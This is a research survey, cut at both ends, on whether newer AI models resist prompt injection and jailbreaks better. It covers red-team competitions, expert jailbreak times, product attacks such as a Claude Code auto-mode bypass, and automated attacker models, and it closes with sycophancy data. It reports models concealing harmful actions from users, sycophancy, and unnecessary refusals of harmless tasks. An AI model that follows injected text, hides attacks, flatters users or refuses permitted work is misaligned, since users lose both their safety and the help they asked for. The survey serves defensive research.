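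Both measures show an improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, but its size is uncertain because the judge's figure fell by half and the program's by only about a quarter. In a check against human reviewers, the judge agreed with them only moderately and tended to miss successful attacks.

Among Google's small models, the attack success rate rose from 17.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the highest of any model in the study. The newer model also completed more tasks when it wasn't under attack, 92.5% compared with 67.5% for the older one.

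Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating it as a sign of security because a cost limit had cut the model's runs short. An agent that stops early may never reach the planted text or may not have time to act on it. By the program's count, attacks succeeded 11.4% of the time on Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% of the time on the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

General ability was a weak predictor of vulnerability across the models. The correlation between the judge's success rate and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, so ability accounted for about 8% of the variation. Models that took more steps to do ordinary tasks tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.5. But attacks were no more likely to succeed on a given model's longer runs, so the number of steps probably isn't the cause.

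The surrounding software made a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had already succeeded and replayed them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks. Only 102 of 456 worked again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original software too, because models' behavior varies between runs, so the change of tools may not explain all of the failures. A warning in the prompt can also help. It cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of tasks and attacks chosen because models were especially vulnerable to them.

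### Harmful prompts can show a different trend

Repeated tests of harmful prompts measure resistance to jailbreaks, not injections. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) compared eight releases of multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, and found that some newer models had become more vulnerable to harmful prompts. The user is the adversary in such a test, so the result does not conflict with a fall in successful injections.

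A new release can improve on one test and get worse on another. Fable 5.1 resisted stored injection attacks much better than Opus 5. But when Anthropic gave the same underlying model 112 harmful computer-use tasks, such as collecting data on people without permission, it refused 85.71% of them, compared with 93.75% for Opus 5.

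## Human attackers: competitions, government testers and attacks on products in use

Many of the stored attacks in the repeated tests came from people competing for prize money. In the competitions themselves, the attackers could adapt to each model's replies. Gray Swan has run two large competitions on agents, and government testers and independent researchers have also attacked commercial systems. People have to do far more work to break some recent systems than earlier ones, but the evidence links this more to developers' efforts than to the models' capability.

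### The 2025 competition

For about four weeks in March and April 2025, Gray Swan offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make agents break their own rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models from eight developers. In 44 scenarios with simulated tools, participants used direct or indirect attacks to try to make the agents do things such as leak private data or take forbidden actions.

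Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, so agents that usually resisted a hostile user were still fairly easy to mislead through a document.

The team then picked 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that were not in the competition. The models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios when given ten. These attacks became the Agent Red Teaming benchmark that Anthropic later retired.

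In 2025, however, Zou and colleagues found that newer models were not clearly more secure than older ones. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. One attack pattern worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 50% on its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, so learning to break one release made it easier to break the next.

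### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, allowed only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. They didn't know which model they were attacking. The organisers asked developers to switch off any separate filters, so the results reflect the models themselves.

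Attackers' success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published results leave out four trial scenarios. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the other 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that the attackers weren't running out of ideas. At a rate of 0.5%, a patient attacker who makes 200 attempts can expect about one success.

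Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. Anthropic released all three within a few months in 2025, so this is closer to a comparison of sizes than of generations. Only Haiku 4.5 reasoned before acting, which probably lowered its rate if it had any effect.

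Part of the gap arises because an attack usually had to stay hidden from the user to count as a success. Dziemian and colleagues also report the share of harmful actions after which the model's final reply met the required conditions, mainly that it gave no hint of the attack. Dividing the success rate by that share gives a rough estimate of how often each model took the harmful action at all.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Share of harmful actions that met the conditions on the reply | Estimated rate of harmful actions |
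|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 24% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 42% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |

The estimates are approximate because the success rates are rounded and nine scenarios used only one of the two criteria. Attacks on Haiku succeeded 2.6 times as often as attacks on Opus when they had to stay hidden, but only about 1.5 times as often when any harmful action counted. Much of Opus's advantage therefore came from replies that revealed the attack to the user. Such a reply helps only if the user can still undo the damage, so it comes too late if the model has already sent their password to a stranger.

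The success rates from the two competitions don't measure how indirect injection changed over the year between them. The rate was 27.1% in the first and 3.2% overall in the second, but the first figure is a share of sessions and the second a share of attempts. Dividing the first competition's successes by its attempts gives about 3.4%, almost the same as in the second. However, the 3.4% includes direct attacks, and the second competition made success harder by requiring concealment. The models and scenarios also changed.

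### Which attacks carry over to other models

Running the same attacks on several models gives a better comparison. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and tried them on all 13 models in the competition and on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in it. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro.

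The collection was slightly unfair to the older model because it included attacks that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none that they had developed against Gemini 3 Pro. That bias is too small to explain the gap. With nine attacks for each of 41 scenarios, at most 369 of the attacks were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on it again, about 36% of the remaining attacks would have worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with at most 19% on Gemini 3 Pro.

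Google's newer model was therefore much better at resisting these particular attacks. The result doesn't show whether greater capability or more defensive training caused this, or how Gemini 3 Pro would have done against people who could study its replies and adapt.

How often an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first broken. The 44 attacks in the collection that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

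Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks able to overcome strong safety training exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. They also found one group of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which is consistent with a shared weakness. But the asymmetry could also arise without one. If attacks simply vary in strength and models in resistance, an attack strong enough to beat the most resistant model will usually beat the others.

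On either explanation, a test that reuses stored attacks can make a new model look more secure than it is. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks (1.6%) had originally worked on Opus 4.5, so the average mostly reflects attacks that had worked on weaker models. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of the whole collection.

### How closely capability and resistance go together

The competitions also let researchers check whether more capable models are harder for people to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions. Attacks tended to succeed less often against models with higher scores, with a correlation of $r=-0.31$ on a scale from −1 to 1.

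The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar comparison using attacks from the 2025 competition. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives an $R^2$ of 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with capability accounts for 9.7% of the variation in robustness. With a single predictor, $R^2$ is the square of the correlation, so the correlation of $-0.31$ corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.096. Capability therefore accounted for about a tenth of the differences in robustness between models in both competitions.

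The Institute concludes that more capable models do not reliably have stronger safeguards. That is a fair reading, but thirteen models are too few to show that the relationship is weak. The correlation in the arena had a p-value of 0.3, so it could easily be due to chance.

A confidence interval shows how wide the range of possibilities is. The usual method first converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

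$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

With $r=-0.31$ and $n=13$, $z$ is −0.32 with a standard error of 0.316. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range for $z$ of −0.94 to 0.30, which converts to correlations from about −0.74 to 0.29. A correlation of −0.74 would mean that capability accounts for more than half of the variation in attack success, while 0.29 would mean that more capable models are slightly easier to attack. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the models as independent and several came from the same developer.

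The Institute's similar figure adds only a little evidence. If it covers the 19 models in the 2025 benchmark, the same method gives a range from about −0.67 to 0.17. The two competitions also tested models from many of the same companies, so their results are not fully independent.

Comparisons between particular models are more informative, and they show that models of similar ability can differ in their resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Zou and colleagues also found large differences between o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of comparable capability.

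Within a family, the more capable model was usually harder to attack in the arena. This was true of the Claude models and of Amazon's Nova models, where Nova 2 Lite was more capable and harder to attack than Nova 1 Premier. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. Capability may still help when the training is similar, as size did in Howe's experiments once the classifiers had trained against attacks. But developers may also give their better or newer models more defensive training, and a competition between finished products can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of capability.

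### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

The AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 systems since November 2023. Its experts pose as malicious users and look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on a given model across many kinds of harmful request. They have found one for every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The share of systems that eventually break therefore shows no trend.

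The time an expert needs is more informative. The Institute compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Experts took 10 minutes to get answers to requests about biological misuse from the older system and over 7 hours from the newer one, about 40 times as long.

This is the clearest sign from human testers that a later system can be much harder to break, but it covers only one pair of systems. The Institute doesn't name them, so they may not be successive models from one developer. The 10 minutes also leaves out much of the work, because the experts used an already public vulnerability on the older system but had to develop their own attack on the newer one. Public knowledge of how to attack a system usually grows after its release, so the newer one may now take less time to break.

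The Institute attributes the improvement mostly to developers' effort. Several companies had added more safety training and separate programs that monitor conversations, and were fixing known jailbreaks faster. But some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks, and a system with strong protection against biological misuse was often much easier to break on other subjects. Such differences within the same model are hard to explain if capability is the main cause of the improvement.

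A model's greater capability can help attackers if its developer doesn't also improve the other defences. For example, the model might understand a language that the weaker program monitoring its conversations does not.

More recent tests also found large differences between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break. All four were frontier models tested under the same conditions. But the Institute broke everything it tested, so a model that withstands one set of tests may still have a universal jailbreak.

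Open-weight models have improved much less. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a model, cheaply train away its refusals and run it without a monitoring program. The developer also can't fix copies people have already downloaded. The Institute's experts broke such models very quickly, about as fast as they broke poorly defended closed models, which a company runs on its own servers.

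This limits how long the safeguards on a new closed model can keep a dangerous ability out of reach, because an open model with similar abilities and removable safeguards may follow within months. In later tests of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

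The ability to remove a model's safeguards matters less for prompt injection. A company that runs an open-weight model as its email assistant is the potential victim, so it has no reason to remove the defences. But the model may not have learned to resist injection very well. In the arena, open-weight models were generally easier to attack than those from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such techniques spread, the cost of running them will matter more than the time a person needs to invent an attack.

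### Attacks on products in use

People usually use a model through a product, whose other software can add or remove weaknesses. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, is an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that could let an outsider steal data from Copilot by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

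EchoLeak showed that indirect injection could threaten a widely used product as well as a simulated one. It is weak evidence of how security changes between generations of models, because the attack also relied on weaknesses in the software around the model, and nobody ran a matched test on an earlier or later model.

In a case from August 2026, a product did perfectly in a large test and then failed against someone who targeted it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which it acts without asking the user to approve each step. A separate classifier blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm tried 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 in auto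 mode.

Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). In 60% to 80% of his attempts, a user's request to summarise a web page led the agent to run an attacker's code, even though the attack gave the model no malicious instruction.

Rehberger tested three versions of the attack only five times each, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is far above the rate implied by the commissioned test, which had no successes in 720 attempts. If those attempts were independent, a true rate above about 0.4% would be unlikely. Repeated runs of one scenario are not really independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%.

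The two results can both be right because they measure different attacks. Rehberger built his attack for the product he was testing, while Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them unchanged on newer ones. In the arena, attacks that had beaten less resistant models often failed on more resistant ones. If the newer Claude models are more resistant than Opus 4.7, we would expect the old attacks to score low against them, whether or not a new attack would work.

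The commissioned test also couldn't show how much protection auto mode adds, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models rarely succeeded even without its safeguards. The average success rate without them was 0.09%, or two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each.

Rehberger considers his results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. He reported the problem to Anthropic. By his account, the company answered that auto mode was working as designed and that its classifier was not a security guarantee. He recommends running such agents in an isolated environment, where a successful attack can do less damage. His results show that Opus 5 can fail badly, but not that it is worse than its predecessor, because he did not compare the two.

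### Why incident counts cannot yet show a trend

It would be useful to count real attacks on each generation of models and see whether the number falls. At present, such a count would mix together several things that change at the same time. Suppose $E$ attacks reach agents in a year, a share $p$ of them succeed, and people notice and report a share $d$ of the successes. The number of reported incidents is then

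$$R=E\,p\,d.$$

A model's resistance affects the success rate $p$, but the public sees only the number of reported incidents, $R$. The same rise in $R$ could mean that models have become much safer or considerably less safe. Suppose reported incidents triple between two generations while attacks increase tenfold. If people notice the same share of successful attacks as before, the success rate has fallen by 70%. If they notice half that share, it has fallen by 40%. If they notice a fifth of it, it has risen by 50%.

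Neither $E$ nor $d$ is easy to estimate. The number of attacks depends on how many people use agents and how much an attacker can gain, and both rise as companies connect agents to more email accounts and payment systems. Victims may never notice a successful injection. Researchers found many of the known flaws, including EchoLeak and the one in Claude Code, by deliberately looking for them, so counts of published flaws also depend on how many researchers search and which products they choose.

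An attack's success rate also depends on more than the model. In the test that Anthropic commissioned, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when OpenAI's coding agent had full access to the computer, and 5.83% succeeded when an automatic reviewer checked the agent's actions.

The choice between human and automatic approval can matter just as much. In a separate experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. They blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. A company that changes its default setting could therefore see many more or many fewer incidents without changing the model. To compare generations, an incident record would need to include the model version, the permissions and safeguards in force, and an estimate of how many attacks failed.

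## Automated attackers that improve with the models

Researchers now often use automated attackers, which are language models, or groups of them, that write an attack, look at how the target responds and try again. An automated attacker can repeat the same search on every new release, which human competitors cannot easily do. But these attackers get stronger as language models improve, so a new generation of models can resist last year's attackers better than the previous generation did and still be no less vulnerable to attackers built from current models.

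### Why a defence's score depends on the attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks that the team adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the twelve change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's stored attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

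The team gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. A defence that fails under these conditions may still stop an attacker with little time or money. But a near-zero success rate for stored attacks is not evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

Running the same adaptive method again from scratch on each successive model is more informative. SecurityWeek reports that Google DeepMind did this in an email scenario, where the method's success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. This is good evidence that the newer model was harder to attack with that method, but it doesn't show how Gemini 2.5 would do against an attacker that had also improved.

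### Four Gemini models against each other

In a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues varied both the attacker and the target. They built 100 scenarios from 249 simulated tools in 53 areas, such as banking, recipes and flights. In each scenario, the user's task requires several tool calls in one area, and the attacker tries to trigger a single call in an unrelated one. The attacker controls part of the last tool result that the model reads. An attack succeeds only if the model's next step calls the intended tool with almost exactly the intended details, so a near miss counts as resistance.

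Because the attacker's goals are harmless, a model can resist only by recognising that a stranger's text has no authority. Kurakin and colleagues add that harmless steps can combine into a harmful one. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they make a ransomware attack. Even so, the test probably overstates how often these models would do something obviously dangerous, because recognising danger also helps them resist.

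The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each Gemini model resisted all of the first 150 attempts.

| Defender | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

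Each column shows one attacker, and newer defenders mostly resist it better. Against 3.6 Flash, for example, resistance rises from 17% for 3.6 Flash itself to 79% for 3.7 Flash and 100% for Argon. The exception is 3.8 Flash, which did slightly worse than 3.7 Flash against two attackers and slightly better against the other two.

Each row shows one defender, and Argon is the strongest attacker in all four. Argon cut 3.8 Flash's resistance to 34%, while no other attacker brought it below 73%. It was also the only one of the four attackers to succeed against Argon as a defender. The three Flash models differ much less from one another as attackers. 3.7 Flash did no better than 3.6 Flash on average across all the defenders in the study.

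The diagonal shows what happens when each model attacks itself, which is closest to a world where attackers and defenders upgrade together. Resistance runs 17%, 82%, 73%, 87%. With 100 scenarios, the standard error of a share $p$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}},$$

or roughly 4 percentage points for the last three figures. The 5-point rise from 3.7 Flash to Argon could therefore be chance, and so could the dip between them. The jump from 17% to 82% is far too large for that. From 3.7 Flash to Argon, resistance to a fixed Argon attacker rose from 31% to 87%, but the matching improvement in attacks cancelled most of that gain.

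Small differences in the table deserve even more caution than the formula suggests, because elsewhere in the report 3.6 Flash's resistance to 3.8 Flash is 17% instead of 11%, although the settings appear to be the same.

Argon is also from a larger tier than the Flash models, so the last step changes both generation and model size. The attackers started with approaches that had worked on an older Gemini model, which may have made the older defenders look worse. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences outside the models, so someone using a Gemini product would have more protection than the models had in these tests.

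Resistance also depends heavily on how many queries the attacker can make. When the limit was raised to 320 queries, Argon's resistance to its own attacks fell from 87% to 66%, and 3.8 Flash's resistance to Argon fell from 34% to 10%. In another run, the Argon attacker could use what it had learned in earlier scenarios, and 3.8 Flash's resistance was only 5% within 150 queries. By contrast, recent Gemini models fail less than 1% of the time on attacks stored from the human competition. A developer who relied on that test alone might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

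Even an adaptive search can miss weaknesses. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general attacker in 60% of scenarios but resisted an attacker restricted to one type of injection in only 36%. The general attacker could also use that type, so it must have missed stronger attacks. The resistance measured against one attacker is therefore an upper limit on resistance to all attackers.

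The open-weight models in Kurakin's study had almost no resistance. Against Argon, with a limit of 150 queries, Kimi K3 resisted in 5% of scenarios, and GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 1% each. Even against the weakest Gemini attacker, none of them resisted in more than 9%. Yet they were good at writing injections. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in only 9% of scenarios when Kimi K3 attacked it, which makes Kimi at least as effective an attacker as 3.8 Flash. The open-weight models also do well on standard capability tests, so resistance evidently does not simply come with capability.

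*ACEA* (2026), a separate arena that pairs attackers with defences, also found that attack success depended heavily on the target model. With the same attacker and the same weak outer defence, attacks succeeded in 70% of rounds against one target and in none against another.

### Using automated attackers for defence

A developer can use a strong attacker to train the next model. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, which it described in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack that worked. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack while still finishing the user's task, so they could not do well by refusing everything. The training used roughly as much compute as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for a production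 model.

The variety of defenders mattered because in early trials with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Those tricks would have been poor training material for the next model, since training on a narrow set of attacks can even make a model more vulnerable to other kinds. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which researchers added machine-written attacks, mostly of two kinds, to a model's training. The success rate of a different kind of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

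GPT-Red became a much stronger attacker than the model it started from. OpenAI tested it on a copy of the scenarios from the human indirect-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-5.5, without the special training or the chance to test its attacks first, did about as well as the humans. According to the paper, people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

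OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and reported large gains:

- On the copied competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards, to below 4% for GPT-5.6.
- On one difficult class of direct injections, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.
- On attacks, datasets and a whole area of work (agentic coding) that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6's resistance ended between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test.

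The company also found no loss of ordinary ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals as the model became safer.

The held-out tests are the best evidence that GPT-5.6 learned something general. But GPT-Red, which supplied the training attacks, was also the attacker in several tests, including the competition scenarios. This is like testing Argon only against 3.8 Flash, because an updated defender faces an unchanged attacker. A harder test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6. Yin's team did this with the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, and their attacker still succeeded in nearly half of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol also showed little improvement over GPT-5.5 on Gray Swan's stored attacks.

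Wallace and colleagues say robustness is "far from solved". GPT-Red had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns and jailbreaks. The researchers hope each better-defended model will help train a stronger attacker, which will then improve the next model. It is uncertain whether this cycle can keep pace with outside attackers, especially since, in Howe's experiments with small classifiers, the compute attackers needed rose more slowly than the compute defenders needed.

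Researchers with much less money have had some success with similar methods. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on attacks that an automated search had tuned against it, making 240 tries per training example. They reused those attacks to train Qwen3.6 27B, so they didn't have to repeat the expensive search on the larger model.

They also changed what the model was learning to imitate. The method behind *Meta-SecAlign*, an earlier defence, rewards safe answers but also penalises a model for moving too far from its undefended version, to preserve its usefulness. Unfortunately, the undefended version often obeys injections, so the penalty pulls the model back towards the behaviour that the training is meant to remove. Let $x$ be an ordinary input and $x'$ the same input with an injection added. An ideal model would ignore the injection and otherwise answer as the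 undefended model does:

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y\mid x')=\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{undefended}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ given input $x$. No ideal model exists, but the trainers added the injections themselves, so they could run the undefended model on the clean input and use its probabilities as the reference.

An adaptive attacker given 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases succeeded in 81.3% of them against the undefended Qwen model, 78.8% against the *Meta-SecAlign* version and 8.8%, or seven cases, against the new version. A separate test on simpler instructions measured how much each change contributed. Stronger training attacks cut the success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new reference cut it to 13.3%. The three versions are the same size and score nearly the same on ordinary tasks, so training must account for the difference.

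The team writes in the paper that it does not think prompt injection is solved. In April, Gavish (2026) had likewise written in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem one solves and moves on from. Most of the attacks that still worked on Chen's model presented the attacker's request as a necessary step in the user's task. An agent has to follow many such steps to be useful, so it is hard to train a model to resist this kind of attack. The defence also assumes that the surrounding software correctly labels untrusted text, and the team switched off the model's reasoning in the main experiments.

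Chen and colleagues also suspect that some frontier models resist injection partly by refusing too much. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of a set of 60 harmless agent tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the undefended Qwen model. Opus 5 completed only one fewer task than Qwen, but it is far more capable and should have done much better. The team found on inspection that unnecessary refusals explained much of the shortfall. Comparing models only by attack success would show the benefit of this caution but not the harmless tasks left undone.

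### The capability gap

If better models are both better attackers and harder targets, the difference in ability between attacker and target might predict whether an attack succeeds. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using jailbreaks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so the models would agree to attack, and used them against 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

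They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro. If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. For each target, the team fitted a straight line between the gap and the log odds of a successful attack. The median line gives a success rate of

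$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.73\,\delta-0.79)}}.$$

When the two sides are equal, this is about 31%. Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast how human attackers would do against future models, assuming a human score of 89.8%.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Success rate implied for a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The paper concluded that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them, and that stronger open models will put existing systems at greater risk. The same curve implies that if attackers and targets improve together, the success rate will stay the same.

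The fit is good for most of the models, but it doesn't show that capability protects them. More capable targets were often newer and had probably received better safety training, which the researchers could not measure. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, and the forecast leaves out the ones that fit poorly. The researchers suspect that the Llama 2 models refused too readily and that the smaller Llama 3 model had received adversarial training. These exceptions suggest that developers can move a model well off the curve by training it differently.

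Kurakin's results also depart from the simple prediction. When each Gemini model attacked itself, the gap was always zero, but attacks succeeded in 83%, 18%, 27% and 13% of scenarios. That study tested injections instead of jailbreaks, so the rates need not match 31%, but they should have been similar to one another if only the gap mattered. The large drop after 3.6 Flash suggests that the defender changed in some way the gap doesn't measure, and better defensive training is a likely explanation.

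The attacker's side has exceptions too. Panfilov and colleagues warned that special training might turn a weak model into a strong attacker, and later work has shown that it can. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) trained an attacker with only 1.5 billion parameters. With up to 260 tries per case, it succeeded in 58% of AgentDojo cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11% against GPT-5 Nano. In the *SecPO* tests, a trained attacker with 4 billion parameters had up to ten attempts per case against the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. It succeeded in 98.1% of cases before the model's defensive training and 1.8% after. GPT-Red is an even clearer example, because it began as GPT-5.5 and further training made it a much better attacker.

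An attacker's size is a poor predictor of its success, even among models with no special training. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight attackers, measuring failures of faithfulness rather than harmful answers, and the small Phi-3.5-mini was the most successful. It succeeded 13.0% of the time against Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, compared with 7.3% for Qwen2 with 72 billion.

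The forecast for human attackers has been more accurate, though not entirely. Stored competition attacks have had little success against recent Gemini models, and experts need increasing time to find a jailbreak, which is consistent with the forecast. But in August 2026, a single researcher got Claude Code with Opus 5 to run his program in most of his attempts. People can look for weaknesses in the whole product, a skill that a test of general knowledge doesn't measure.

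In practice, a new model has to withstand the best attacker model that a criminal can get to help. Chen's *SecPO* found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help build injection attacks, while recent Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models agreed. In Kurakin's tests, Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight attacker against Gemini 4 Argon, but succeeded in about 3% of scenarios, compared with 13% when Argon attacked itself. For now, those refusals may give the defenders of the best closed models some advantage. That advantage will shrink if someone jailbreaks a frontier model into helping or if an open-weight model becomes as good an attacker as Argon.

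## Sycophancy across sizes, training stages and releases

A user can trigger sycophancy without any skill at attacking models, just by stating an opinion. Since 2022, researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether larger and newer models are less sycophantic, partly because they used the term for different behaviours. A model can improve on one kind of sycophancy while getting worse on another, and the main comparisons of successive releases do not show that sycophancy is declining overall.

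### Echoing, giving way and flattering

A model echoes when it agrees with an opinion the user has stated. In a widely used test by Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model which of two positions it supports on a question of philosophy, politics or language research. A model that ignored the user's views would agree with the user about half the time.

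A model gives way when it drops a correct answer because the user objects. It flatters when it praises or reassures the user, or accepts the premise of a question, where an honest adviser would not. One test of flattery uses posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, limited to cases where the forum judged the poster to be in the wrong.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested all three behaviours in three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Pretraining produces the base model, which then goes through supervised fine-tuning on good answers and preference training on people's comparisons of answers. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

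| Behaviour | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way | SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
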